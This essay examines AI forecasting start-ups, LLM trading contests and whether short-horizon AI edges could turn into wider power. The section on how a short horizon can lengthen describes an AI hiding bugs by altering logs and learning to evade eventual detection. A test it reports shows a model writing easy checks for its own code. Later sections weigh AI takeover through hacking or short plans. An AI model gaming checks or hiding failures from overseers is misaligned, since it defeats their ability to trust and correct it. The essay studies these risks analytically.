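Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes start-ups that sell AI forecasts. These companies usually take an existing language model and add a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for betting on events. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance.

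Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, puts the final sum at roughly $1.9 million and says Summer made it before the company existed, but Agarwal led an investment in Preseen and so isn't neutral. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. That ranking suggests somebody compared the figure with Kalshi's data, but there seems to be no public audit or list of the trades.

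Without seeing the trades, it's hard to rule out luck. Someone who makes fair bets with no edge has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money 55,000 times, so if a million people tried, up to 18 would succeed on average. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, though few of them take such large risks. The best reason to credit Summer with some skill is that his bots have also done well in tournaments scored by other people. One finished first out of 164 in a bot contest in autumn 2025.

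If the money grew at a steady rate, it doubled about every two weeks. Halfway through, Summer would have had about $8,200, so a 5% bet would have been about $410, which most markets can easily absorb. By the end, a 5% bet would have been $97,000. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars and bank failures, and the median market had $82,000 in total trading.

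Another seven months at the same rate would have produced about $108 billion. Kalshi's entire trading volume was nearly $18 billion a month in mid-2026, and roughly 80% of that was sports, according to *She Turned Celebrity Gossip Into a $22 Billion Company* (Small, 2026). When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. His strategy therefore seems to have reached its capacity at around $2 million, a five-thousandth of the limit that Renaissance sets for Medallion.

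The AI's main advantage may have been cheap forecasts. FutureSearch, another of the start-ups, says its research and forecasting cost about $0.60 a question. With a 5% edge, a $12 bet covers that. A forecast from a team of skilled humans can cost more than $10,000. Covering that at the same edge would take a bet of more than $200,000, far more than most of these markets could absorb. So an AI can profit from small pricing errors that even a better human forecaster would have no reason to look for.

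People can make as much on Kalshi without having an AI do the forecasting. Edwin Dorsey, a former investigative journalist, made nearly $2 million there in 2026, according to Mint's *Who is the mystery trader Kenobi?*. Almost half came from a single bet that Jensen Huang would return to Nvidia.

FutureSearch's own results are less clear. According to Alexander, it claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is built so that general rises and falls in share prices roughly cancel out. He believes the claim but gives no trading record. Hindustan Times reports a smaller gain of 6% on Kalshi between June and September 2026, from a starting sum of $100,000. That could easily be luck, because someone who placed fifty even-money bets of $2,000 each would typically finish about $14,000 up or down by chance.

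FutureSearch looks for the questions where its AI's forecast differs most from the market price, but a large difference can also mean that the AI is wrong. In February 2026, the price on Kalshi implied a 50% chance that xAI would have a top-ranked AI model that year, while FutureSearch's system estimated 78%. That estimate rested mainly on xAI probably having had one in January already, but the system's explanation left open whether January's ranking would count under Kalshi's rules.

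Even a good forecast can be hard to trade on. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a professional high-frequency trader pointed out that a prediction market may have buyers at 20 cents and sellers at 80. A forecaster who is sure the right price is 60 can't profit by buying at 80, and has to post an offer and hope that someone less well informed accepts it.

### Are the forecasts better than people's?

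The best-known public contest between human and AI forecasters is the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season. It has about fifty questions about subjects such as elections, wars and oil prices. Forecasters earn more points the closer their estimates are to the truth and the longer they stay close. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third out of 1,283. That July, Metaculus's forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

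Luck can greatly affect a ranking based on fifty questions. Preseen's bot placed third in the spring but missed the top five in the summer. In early 2026, Metaculus ran a larger test, with ten professional forecasters and the leading bots answering the same 99 questions. The best bot averaged 20.5 points a question, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4 to 26.5. The gap between the best and worst professionals was less than 7 points, so even 99 questions were too few to rank them reliably. With fifty questions, the intervals would be about 40% wider.

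In that test, Metaculus also combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The bots' team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals' team, a gap small enough to be chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems and skilled human forecasters had become statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark it runs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, accepts that finding but compares the bots' Cup results to exhibition matches. The best AI systems are probably about as good as the best humans on this kind of question, and the summer Cup is too small to show they are better.

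A tournament winner may have no edge in a market, because the price may already be just as accurate. The hedge fund Bridgewater tested its AIA Forecaster against market prices by having it make live forecasts on 64 prediction markets in August 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, Bridgewater's researchers said that 64 markets were too few to tell whether the system was more or less accurate than the prices.

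### How much better could forecasts get?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that trained humans are already close to the best possible accuracy.

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets, makes a similar case. In that study, the markets' errors were only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's when predicting American football games, and 6% smaller when predicting films' box-office takings. If large crowds with money at stake barely beat a simple formula, there may be little left to predict.

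Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that football is a poor guide because leagues work hard to keep teams evenly matched. He compares Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Markets improved on guessing 50% every time by 0.04 in the football data, while Metaculus's professionals improved on it by 0.13 on their questions. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best humans.

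To estimate how far AI could surpass top human forecasters, Alexander assumed that it would improve on them by as much as various earlier advances had improved on what came before. On that assumption, if a market put the chance of something that was going to happen at 50%, the best possible AI would on average forecast between 54% and 62%. He admits that the calculation is rough and that he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic.

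Even the low end would be valuable to a trader. Someone who pays 50 cents for a contract with a 54% chance of paying out has an edge of 8%, more than five times that of a bettor who wins 50.75% of even-money bets. So even if Kapoor and Narayanan are nearly right about the limit, a slightly better forecaster could still get rich, as long as enough people took the other side of the bets.

### Language models that trade for themselves

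Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, gives language models real money to trade. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models received $10,000 each to bet on cryptocurrencies and could use leverage. Ross explains in *Zero alpha* that every three minutes each model got an update on the market and its own positions and had to decide whether to buy, sell or hold.

After just over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four had lost between 42% and 59% of their money, and the six together were down about 30%. Nof1 had warned in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that early successes "may be the result of luck".

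In the next season, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests, which ran for two weeks and tested things such as defensive trading and high leverage. Each model received $10,000 per contest. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Nof1's founder said the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average (quoted in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, 2025). If so, the other seven models made money in only 2 of their 28 attempts.

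Some of them traded far too much. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that each trade is worth $5,000 and costs 5 basis points, or $2.50. Grok's trades would cost about $400 and Qwen's about $3,500, more than a third of its starting money, so Qwen would need a real edge just to break even.

Longer and more careful tests give little sign of a reliable edge either:

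- Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices for American shares and prediction-market contracts. Models that people rated highly in conversation did not necessarily trade better.
- Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared several trading programs, each running on several language models, in live share and cryptocurrency markets. The choice of program affected the results more than the choice of model.
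- In a live test on currencies, Qwen made the largest profit, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*.

The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 public contests of this sort. The median model made money in only two of them. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but that is weak evidence of skill, because if eight models traded at random with no trading costs, at least one would make money more than 99% of the time.

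These contests may understate what language models can do for a professional trader. The models had little access to the private research and fast trading systems that hedge funds use. They also had to decide when and how much to trade, and Nof1's founder says they do both badly. A model that only supplied forecasts to a well-designed trading system would avoid those mistakes.

### Tests on the past

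Investors normally test a trading strategy by running it on old prices. This works badly with a language model whose training data covers the period, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias. For example, a 2026 model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 can draw on text describing that month's crash in share prices and the recovery that followed.

Telling a model to forget the outcomes doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A model can also find the answer through a web search if the search engine misdates an article or a page was changed after it was published.

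Even a tiny leak matters when the edge is small. Suppose a forecaster with no skill gets half of all even-money bets right, but the answers to 1.5% of the questions have leaked. It will get all of those right and half of the rest, for a hit rate of 50.75%. This is the same figure attributed to Mercer, but the forecaster's edge would disappear in live trading.

Some early claims that AI had matched or beaten skilled human forecasters probably had this flaw. In 2024 one team reported that its system slightly beat Metaculus's human crowd on 177 questions whose answers were already known, but the result didn't hold up on a different set. Testing on past questions can still be useful if developers strictly exclude everything written after the forecast date. Several of the best bots come from teams that test this way, though other bots have done equally well without such testing.

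### Funds run by machine learning

Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. It has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). Both figures come from one unnamed person, and Bridgewater declined to comment. If the fund had held $5 billion all year, it would have made about $550 million, hundreds of times what Summer made on Kalshi.

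The AIA fund's 11% return was unremarkable that year. Bridgewater's main fund gained 34%, and a large quantitative fund at its rival AQR gained 19.6%. We can't tell from one year of returns whether the AIA fund has an edge, especially without knowing how much risk it took. Bridgewater also hasn't said how much of the gain came from language models and how much from older kinds of machine learning.

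Trading programs that learn could also make money without forecasting any better, by learning not to compete with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that work well. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in normal competition.

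The programs came to avoid large trades in two ways. When prices were fairly easy to interpret, each program learned that if it made a large trade, its rivals would trade more aggressively later, so it held back. When prices were very noisy, a program that tried a large trade and lost money through bad luck often never tried one again. All the programs then became too cautious, which happened to benefit them as a group.

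In the earlier example of ten traders with the same forecast, competition cut their combined profit from $1,700 to $500. If they all learned to hold back, they could recover up to $1,200. So a group of similar AI traders might keep more of a shared edge than the competitive model predicts, at the expense of everyone else in the market. But Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied simple programs in a simulated market. In a real market, outsiders can also enter and take the profit that the others leave.

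### How long an AI forecaster's edge lasts

AI forecasters seem to do best on questions that settle within weeks or months. FutureSearch skips markets that settle within ten days, because insiders and people watching closely may know more than its AI can find online. It also skips sports and cryptocurrencies, where specialists have better data. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks humans may still be better at forecasting years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

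AI systems have also been weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in about late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A newer test is under way. People need such forecasts to choose between two policies, though bettors can often do without them.

Rivals can catch up quickly. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the summer 2026 Cup, says he built it in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. By late 2026 general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised forecasters, so if a start-up stopped improving, its customers could soon get equally good forecasts elsewhere.

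Preseen and Mantic already sell forecasts to investors, so they are examples of short-horizon advisors. Selling forecasts makes sense if a founder's current markets are too small for more profitable bets, but a system that could make money in the much larger share and currency markets would probably be kept private, as Medallion has been. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. He expects that when one does start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while."

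## Would short-horizon edges bring lasting power outside markets?

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals, and that people who use such systems could compete with an AI that plans years ahead. If they're right, someone with a short-term AI advisor has little to fear from a rival who plans further ahead. Whether the advisor would also make its user powerful depends on who else has one and how closely the contest resembles a market.

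### AI advisors and AI chief executives

Barak and Edelman respond to the fear that an AI with its own long-term goals could defeat humanity. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build such an AI. But it would face people who have powerful AI tools, so it would have to be more capable than the people and their tools combined, and they doubt that it would be.

A goal is short-term, in their sense, if someone can judge the result on its own merits without waiting years. Designing a bridge counts because engineers can test a design before anyone builds it, but choosing a company's strategy for the next decade doesn't. Their short-term AI may also act, for example by driving a car, whereas a short-horizon advisor only gives forecasts.

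They expect the returns to intelligence to shrink as the horizon lengthens, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. To illustrate what this means for a company, they describe two ways of using AI:

- An "AI advisor" simulates the effects of a decision and perhaps makes suggestions, but people decide. It has to explain its advice in terms of something they can measure, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share.
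- An "AI CEO" picks a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks to it. The company has to follow it blindly, like a chess player who sacrifices a queen because a program has checked every reply.

They find AI advisors plausible but see little or no evidence that an AI CEO's strategies would work, because companies face far more chance than chess players do. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI CEO blindly.

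Training is another obstacle. If each step of a plan carries a 1% risk of a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. A system rewarded only at the end of a very long plan would therefore almost never succeed, and would have little to learn from.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed in the comments that AI's main advantage would be in short, well-defined tasks. But he thinks most long-range planning consists of short pieces of thinking about distant events. For example, someone can write a ten-year plan in an afternoon. If he's right, a system that learned only from short tasks might still plan fairly well.

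### What Swedish test scores can tell us

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on intelligence than other skilled work does. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to the men's later occupations. The average man scores about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
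|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Some researchers argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company or country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. But chief executives of large companies score lower than doctors, while earning three times as much.

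This is weak evidence, because companies also select leaders for other traits. Suppose intelligence is one of ten unrelated traits that matter equally, and companies choose leaders from the top one in 1,000 people by total score. Those leaders will average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, close to the Swedish figure. Yet in this model, more intelligence always raises a candidate's score. Someone who was average in the other nine traits but ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would also make the top one in 1,000.

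The scores also rise with company size, so intelligence may help, or larger companies may at least look for more of it. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, conceded that this "might be the weakest" point in the essay and said good evidence on the subject is very hard to find. He added that even if smarter chief executives do better, ordinary ones might get the same benefit from short-term AI.

### Growth that doesn't settle down

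Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, thinks the essay misapplies chaos theory. The atmosphere stays within bounds and eventually settles into the same statistical pattern whatever happens today. Resources and technology are not near any such limit, and economic output has grown for centuries without settling down. Someone who builds a factory or invents a machine can therefore have a lasting and fairly predictable effect.

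Barak replied that one can split the future into a predictable part and a chaotic part. Simple rules capture the predictable part about as well as anything can, and over long periods the chaotic part is noise. Complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to that noise, so they may do worse.

Both points seem right, and together they favour the holder of a good short-horizon edge more than the long-range planner. "Gather resources and reinvest them" is a simple rule that needs no special foresight. If one country's economy grows by 3% a year and its rival's by 2%, the ratio between them doubles in about 71 years. At 10% against 3%, it doubles in under 11. A short-horizon edge that kept its owner growing faster than everyone else could therefore lead to dominance without any long-range forecasts, although in markets capacity limits and imitation prevent this.

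### How a short horizon can lengthen

Christiano's main objection was that developers might create AI with long-term goals by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software:

1. The company rewards the AI for good results in the first hour after release, because running code is a better test than reading it.
2. The AI learns that it can also earn the reward by hiding problems, for instance by altering the logs.
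3. Weeks later the company discovers this and trains the AI not to do it.
4. The AI learns either to stop cheating, or to stop cheating in ways that the company will eventually catch.

An AI that has learned to avoid eventual discovery has acquired a longer horizon, even though the company only wanted it to do a short task. Choosing among systems could have the same result without retraining any of them. If 95% of systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, a company that discards the systems that cheat will keep the 5%. In 2022 Christiano made a wild guess that there was a 40% chance cheating would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

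Edelman objected that this requires businesses to ignore a danger that hurts them first. He compared using such an AI to shoddy accounting, which companies take expensive steps to avoid. His argument is persuasive for failures a company can see, but less so for an AI that has learned to hide its failures.

A training method called MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) may also offer a technical remedy. It rewards an AI for each step separately and adds an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future. The AI gets no credit for how later steps turn out, so it has no incentive to set up a trick now and benefit from it later.

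In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote the checks for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy checks, and MONA avoided this. Barak and Edelman had used almost the same example in their essay to argue that an AI wouldn't learn this trick if developers trained it on each task separately. The experiment supports them, but it also confirms that rewarding several steps together can cause the problem. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two-step tasks and simple grid worlds, so it's unclear how well it would work for an advisor that gives thousands of related answers.

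### Winning with short plans

Another commenter argued that a superintelligent AI with no advantage in long-range planning wouldn't make long-range plans, but would use its advantage in engineering or hacking to win quickly. Edelman responded to a similar criticism by asking why such an AI would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with equally good short-term tools.

His question is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it is not very reassuring. Barak and Edelman deny that long-range planners will dominate, but they don't rule out dominance by whoever has the best short-range tools. They expect "all sides" to have advanced technology. If one side's tools were much better than everyone else's, their argument would give the other sides little reason to feel safe.

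### What made trading work

Trading firms have four advantages that don't always exist elsewhere: quick scoring of their forecasts, many independent bets, winnings they can stake on any later bet, and prices that already reflect long-run value. The table gives a rough judgement of how far other activities share them.

| | Quick scoring | Many independent bets | Winnings usable anywhere | A price for long-run value |
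|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to capacity | Yes |
| Online product experiments | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, only rough substitutes |
| Research and engineering | Often | Sometimes | Partly | Rarely |
| Cyber operations | Often | Partly | Rarely | No |
| War and diplomacy | In battle, sometimes | Rarely | Partly | No |

### Online product experiments

Large websites test changes by showing the old version to some users and the new version to others, chosen at random. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a case from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested a small change to how Bing displayed ad headlines. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

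Such successes are rare. Only about 10 to 20% of experiments at Bing and Google produce an improvement. But Kohavi and Thomke report that the many small improvements Bing makes every month together raised its revenue per search by 10 to 25% a year. Over five years, those rates would multiply revenue per search by between 1.6 and 3.1.

Size helps a company find small improvements. If 5% of visitors buy something, a company needs about 120,000 visitors in each group of an experiment to reliably detect a relative change of 5%. To detect a change of 0.5%, it needs about 12 million, because an effect one tenth the size takes 100 times as many visitors. Better products attract more visitors, who make it possible to find further improvements, so this kind of edge partly renews itself.

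The experiments lack a reliable measure of long-run value. A bug once made Bing show some users very poor results. They searched over 10% more and clicked on more advertisements, so revenue per user rose by over 30%. A company that maximised searches or revenue per user would have kept the bug and eventually lost its users. Bing's managers therefore preferred to count how often people came back, which changes slowly and is harder to improve.

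Between 2009 and 2017, Bing's share of searches on American personal computers rose from 8% to 23%. Experiments were probably not the only reason, since Microsoft also made Bing the default on its own software. Despite years of steady gains, Bing never came close to displacing Google, which was also running thousands of experiments.

### Research and engineering

Barak and Edelman expect an "AI engineer" to be much more useful than an AI CEO. A programmer can test code by running it, and a mathematician can check a proof far more easily than find one. Even a discovery that took humanity thousands of years can be easy to teach. Undergraduates learn quantum mechanics, for example.

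Some research takes much longer to give answers. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed to the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving it long before anyone knew whether the programme would succeed, and Grigori Perelman completed the proof some twenty years later. In medicine, a chemist may learn within days whether a molecule sticks to its target, but learning whether it helps patients takes years. An advisor that improved only the quick tests would leave the rest of the work as slow as before.

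Knowledge also leaks to rivals. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed American firms and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. A patent can delay copying, but the applicant has to publish the method. If a company gains 10% on its rivals every year but loses each gain after one year, its lead stays at 10% and doesn't compound.

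### When the gains improve the edge itself

AI research may be an exception because better AI can do more of the research, finding improvements faster and producing still better AI. The size of the initial edge then matters less than whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and making it twice as efficient doubles the pace of research. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the first doubling of total research takes a year, the next three take:

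| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates until something else limits it, while if *r* is below 1, progress slows even though the AI keeps improving. Christiano conservatively guessed that doubling research effort lets developers get the same result with a quarter of the computing power, which makes *r* equal to 2. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both outcomes.

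Even if *r* is 2, a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent the acceleration. If making AI four times as efficient only doubles the pace of research, every doubling takes a year. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that if AI improves mainly because developers use more chips, self-improvement requires acquiring resources, not just cleverness.

Small versions of the loop already exist. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The improvement fed back into the next model, but a 1% saving is far too little to sustain the loop by itself.

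Experiments on whether AI speeds up programmers have had mixed results. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers thought they had become faster. In February 2026 it reported newer results, mostly from late 2025, in which some of the same programmers took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less time to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had withheld tasks from the study they didn't want to do without AI.

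Even a large gain in programming speed can have a modest effect on research overall. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, cutting programming time by 18% speeds up their work by about 10%, and instant programming would only double their speed. METR's experiments also measured individual tasks, using tools that are now about a year old. The results suggest that AI's contribution to the loop is growing, but they can't show whether a laboratory's progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips.

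A trader could try to enter this loop by buying computing power. In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2023) imagines someone who trains a huge model to predict share prices and spends the winnings on more computing power, which improves the model, until they own the whole economy. He replies that every hedge fund is already doing this and most of the people involved aren't billionaires. To keep winning, the model has to predict all the other computers in the market, and their owners are improving them too. This is a good argument against a slight edge growing into dominance. It is weaker against someone whose model is far ahead of all the others, although that person would still face market impact.

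### Cyber operations

A short-horizon edge could be very useful in hacking, because attackers usually learn quickly whether an attack has worked and can try many targets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Barak has described hacking as a fairly well-specified task, since people already catalogue and score security flaws.

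An edge in hacking doesn't compound as money does, because access to one company's computers does little to help break into an unrelated company. Break-in attempts are also less independent than they look, because thousands of computers may share the same flaw. Once the software's maker fixes that flaw, the attack stops working on every computer whose owner installs the update.

Using a secret method also risks giving it away. The US National Security Agency had a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it, and the next month other people used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. The agency lost its exclusive edge, but the flaw remained dangerous for a while after it was known because many owners hadn't installed the fix Microsoft had released in March.

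Barak expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, with better AI helping both. He and Edelman suggest that AI could also help people build software with mathematically proven security. Christiano agrees that defenders might win in computer security even against much more capable attackers, though he said in 2022 that this wasn't yet the case. He worries more about targets that are harder to secure, and about people having to rely for protection on AI systems that may themselves have harmful goals.

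### War and diplomacy

Short-range forecasts have military value. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German naval messages and helped convoys avoid submarines. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its Atlantic submarines' Enigma machines, and the codebreakers lost access for about ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading an important British naval cipher. Each side had an information advantage like the private wire in Kelly's example, and could lose it suddenly if the other changed its ciphers.

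A small edge can grow within a battle. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a model in 1916 in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side loses troops at a rate equal to the number of enemies times their effectiveness, so the side that gets ahead faces less and less fire. In this model, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. If two armies are equally large but one is 1.5% more effective, that army destroys the other with 12% of its own troops left. With a 10% advantage, it has 30% left.

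By the same formula, an army that is 1.5% less effective needs only 0.75% more troops to make up the difference. Real armies also retreat, call for help and have bad luck, so an edge that small would rarely decide the outcome. But a large advantage across many small engagements could be decisive, particularly if the winner kept captured territory or factories and the loser couldn't replace its losses.

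Whole wars offer far fewer opportunities to use an edge. A ruler who fights five wars, with a 50% chance of winning each, has a 3.1% chance of winning them all. With a 50.75% chance in each war, this rises to only 3.4%, and even with 60% it is 7.8%. A ruler who risks the country each time is like the bettor who stakes everything, because one defeat can end the series.

Diplomacy is even less like trading. Governments sign few important treaties, it may take decades to find out whether one worked, and there's no market price for a good reputation. Tricking an ally may look like a success this month but make every later negotiation harder.

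In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Barak noted that its planning component looked no further ahead than a chess program's. But a game has fixed rules and ends within hours, and Cicero could play many more afterwards. Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with persuasion in general, and give the example of trying to take a bone from a dog. One commenter replied that a person is still better at this than another dog, because a person can offer the dog something it wants more.

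### What money can buy

Short-horizon edges work best in markets, so the easiest way to gain power elsewhere might be to get rich by trading and spend the money outside markets. Trading fortunes are huge for individuals but small beside the budgets of large states. The US federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 financial year, or $19 billion a day. Medallion's trading profits from 1988 to 2018 would have covered about five and a half days of that spending. The more than $40 billion Jane Street has reportedly taken in from trading in 2026 would cover about two days.

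The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024. In the earlier example, the owners of a fund limited to $10 billion invested their payouts at 7% and had $334 billion after 22 years, which would pay for the US military for about four months at that rate of spending.

AI has also become too expensive for most trading fortunes to dominate. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, more than Medallion made in 31 years. A rich trader could still buy a large stake in an AI company or fund a good laboratory, but would be one of several very wealthy backers in the field.

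Money can buy much more influence in a small contest. Dozens of governments spend less than $5 billion a year, less than Medallion made in a typical year of the 2010s. In a large democracy, rich people often spend against each other. In 2016 Mercer was among Donald Trump's biggest donors, while Simons gave millions to support Hillary Clinton, so profits from the same fund helped pay for both sides. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only American Samoa. Silvio Berlusconi became prime minister of Italy three times, but he also owned the country's main private television channels.

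Traders have occasionally beaten a government directly. In September 1992 George Soros's fund bet about $10 billion that Britain could not keep the pound at its promised exchange rate. The Bank of England bought so many pounds to defend the rate that speculators could sell heavily without driving the price down. Britain gave up the rate, and Soros's fund made about $1 billion. But he won because the government had committed to a rate it couldn't maintain, and the victory gave him no control over what Britain did next.

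Other governments intervened in markets or changed the rules. In August 1998, Hong Kong's authorities bought about $15 billion of shares to defeat speculators betting on a fall. The next month, Malaysia restricted the movement of money out of the country.

The British East India Company is probably the best historical example of commercial wealth turning into political rule. It used its profits and borrowed money to hire soldiers, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which paid for more soldiers and further conquests. By the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's own. Its power compounded because it could seize the resources of divided rivals, which a financial trading firm can't do. Even so, Parliament gradually brought the company under its control, and in 1858 the British government took over its territory.

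### How others respond to great wealth

The very rich may attract tax collectors, competition authorities and rulers who see them as a threat, as well as the regulators who watch trading firms. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and the state later took most of his oil company. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised Chinese regulators in public, they halted his company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

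A trading fortune is easier to hide than an oil company, and a quiet owner may avoid trouble for decades, as most of Renaissance's partners have. But an owner who tries to dominate others has to use the money openly. Mercer's political spending drew protests and divided Renaissance, and in 2017 he stepped down as co-chief executive.

Even with a very good edge, dominating everyone else combined would also take time. Suppose a contestant starts with 1% of the resources and gains 10% a year relative to everyone else. Matching all the others combined would take 48 years. If rivals copy the method after three years, the contestant has only about 1.3% of the resources when the gains stop. If the edge instead doubled the contestant's relative resources every year, matching the others would take less than seven years, which leaves them much less time to copy the method, change the rules or join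 forces.
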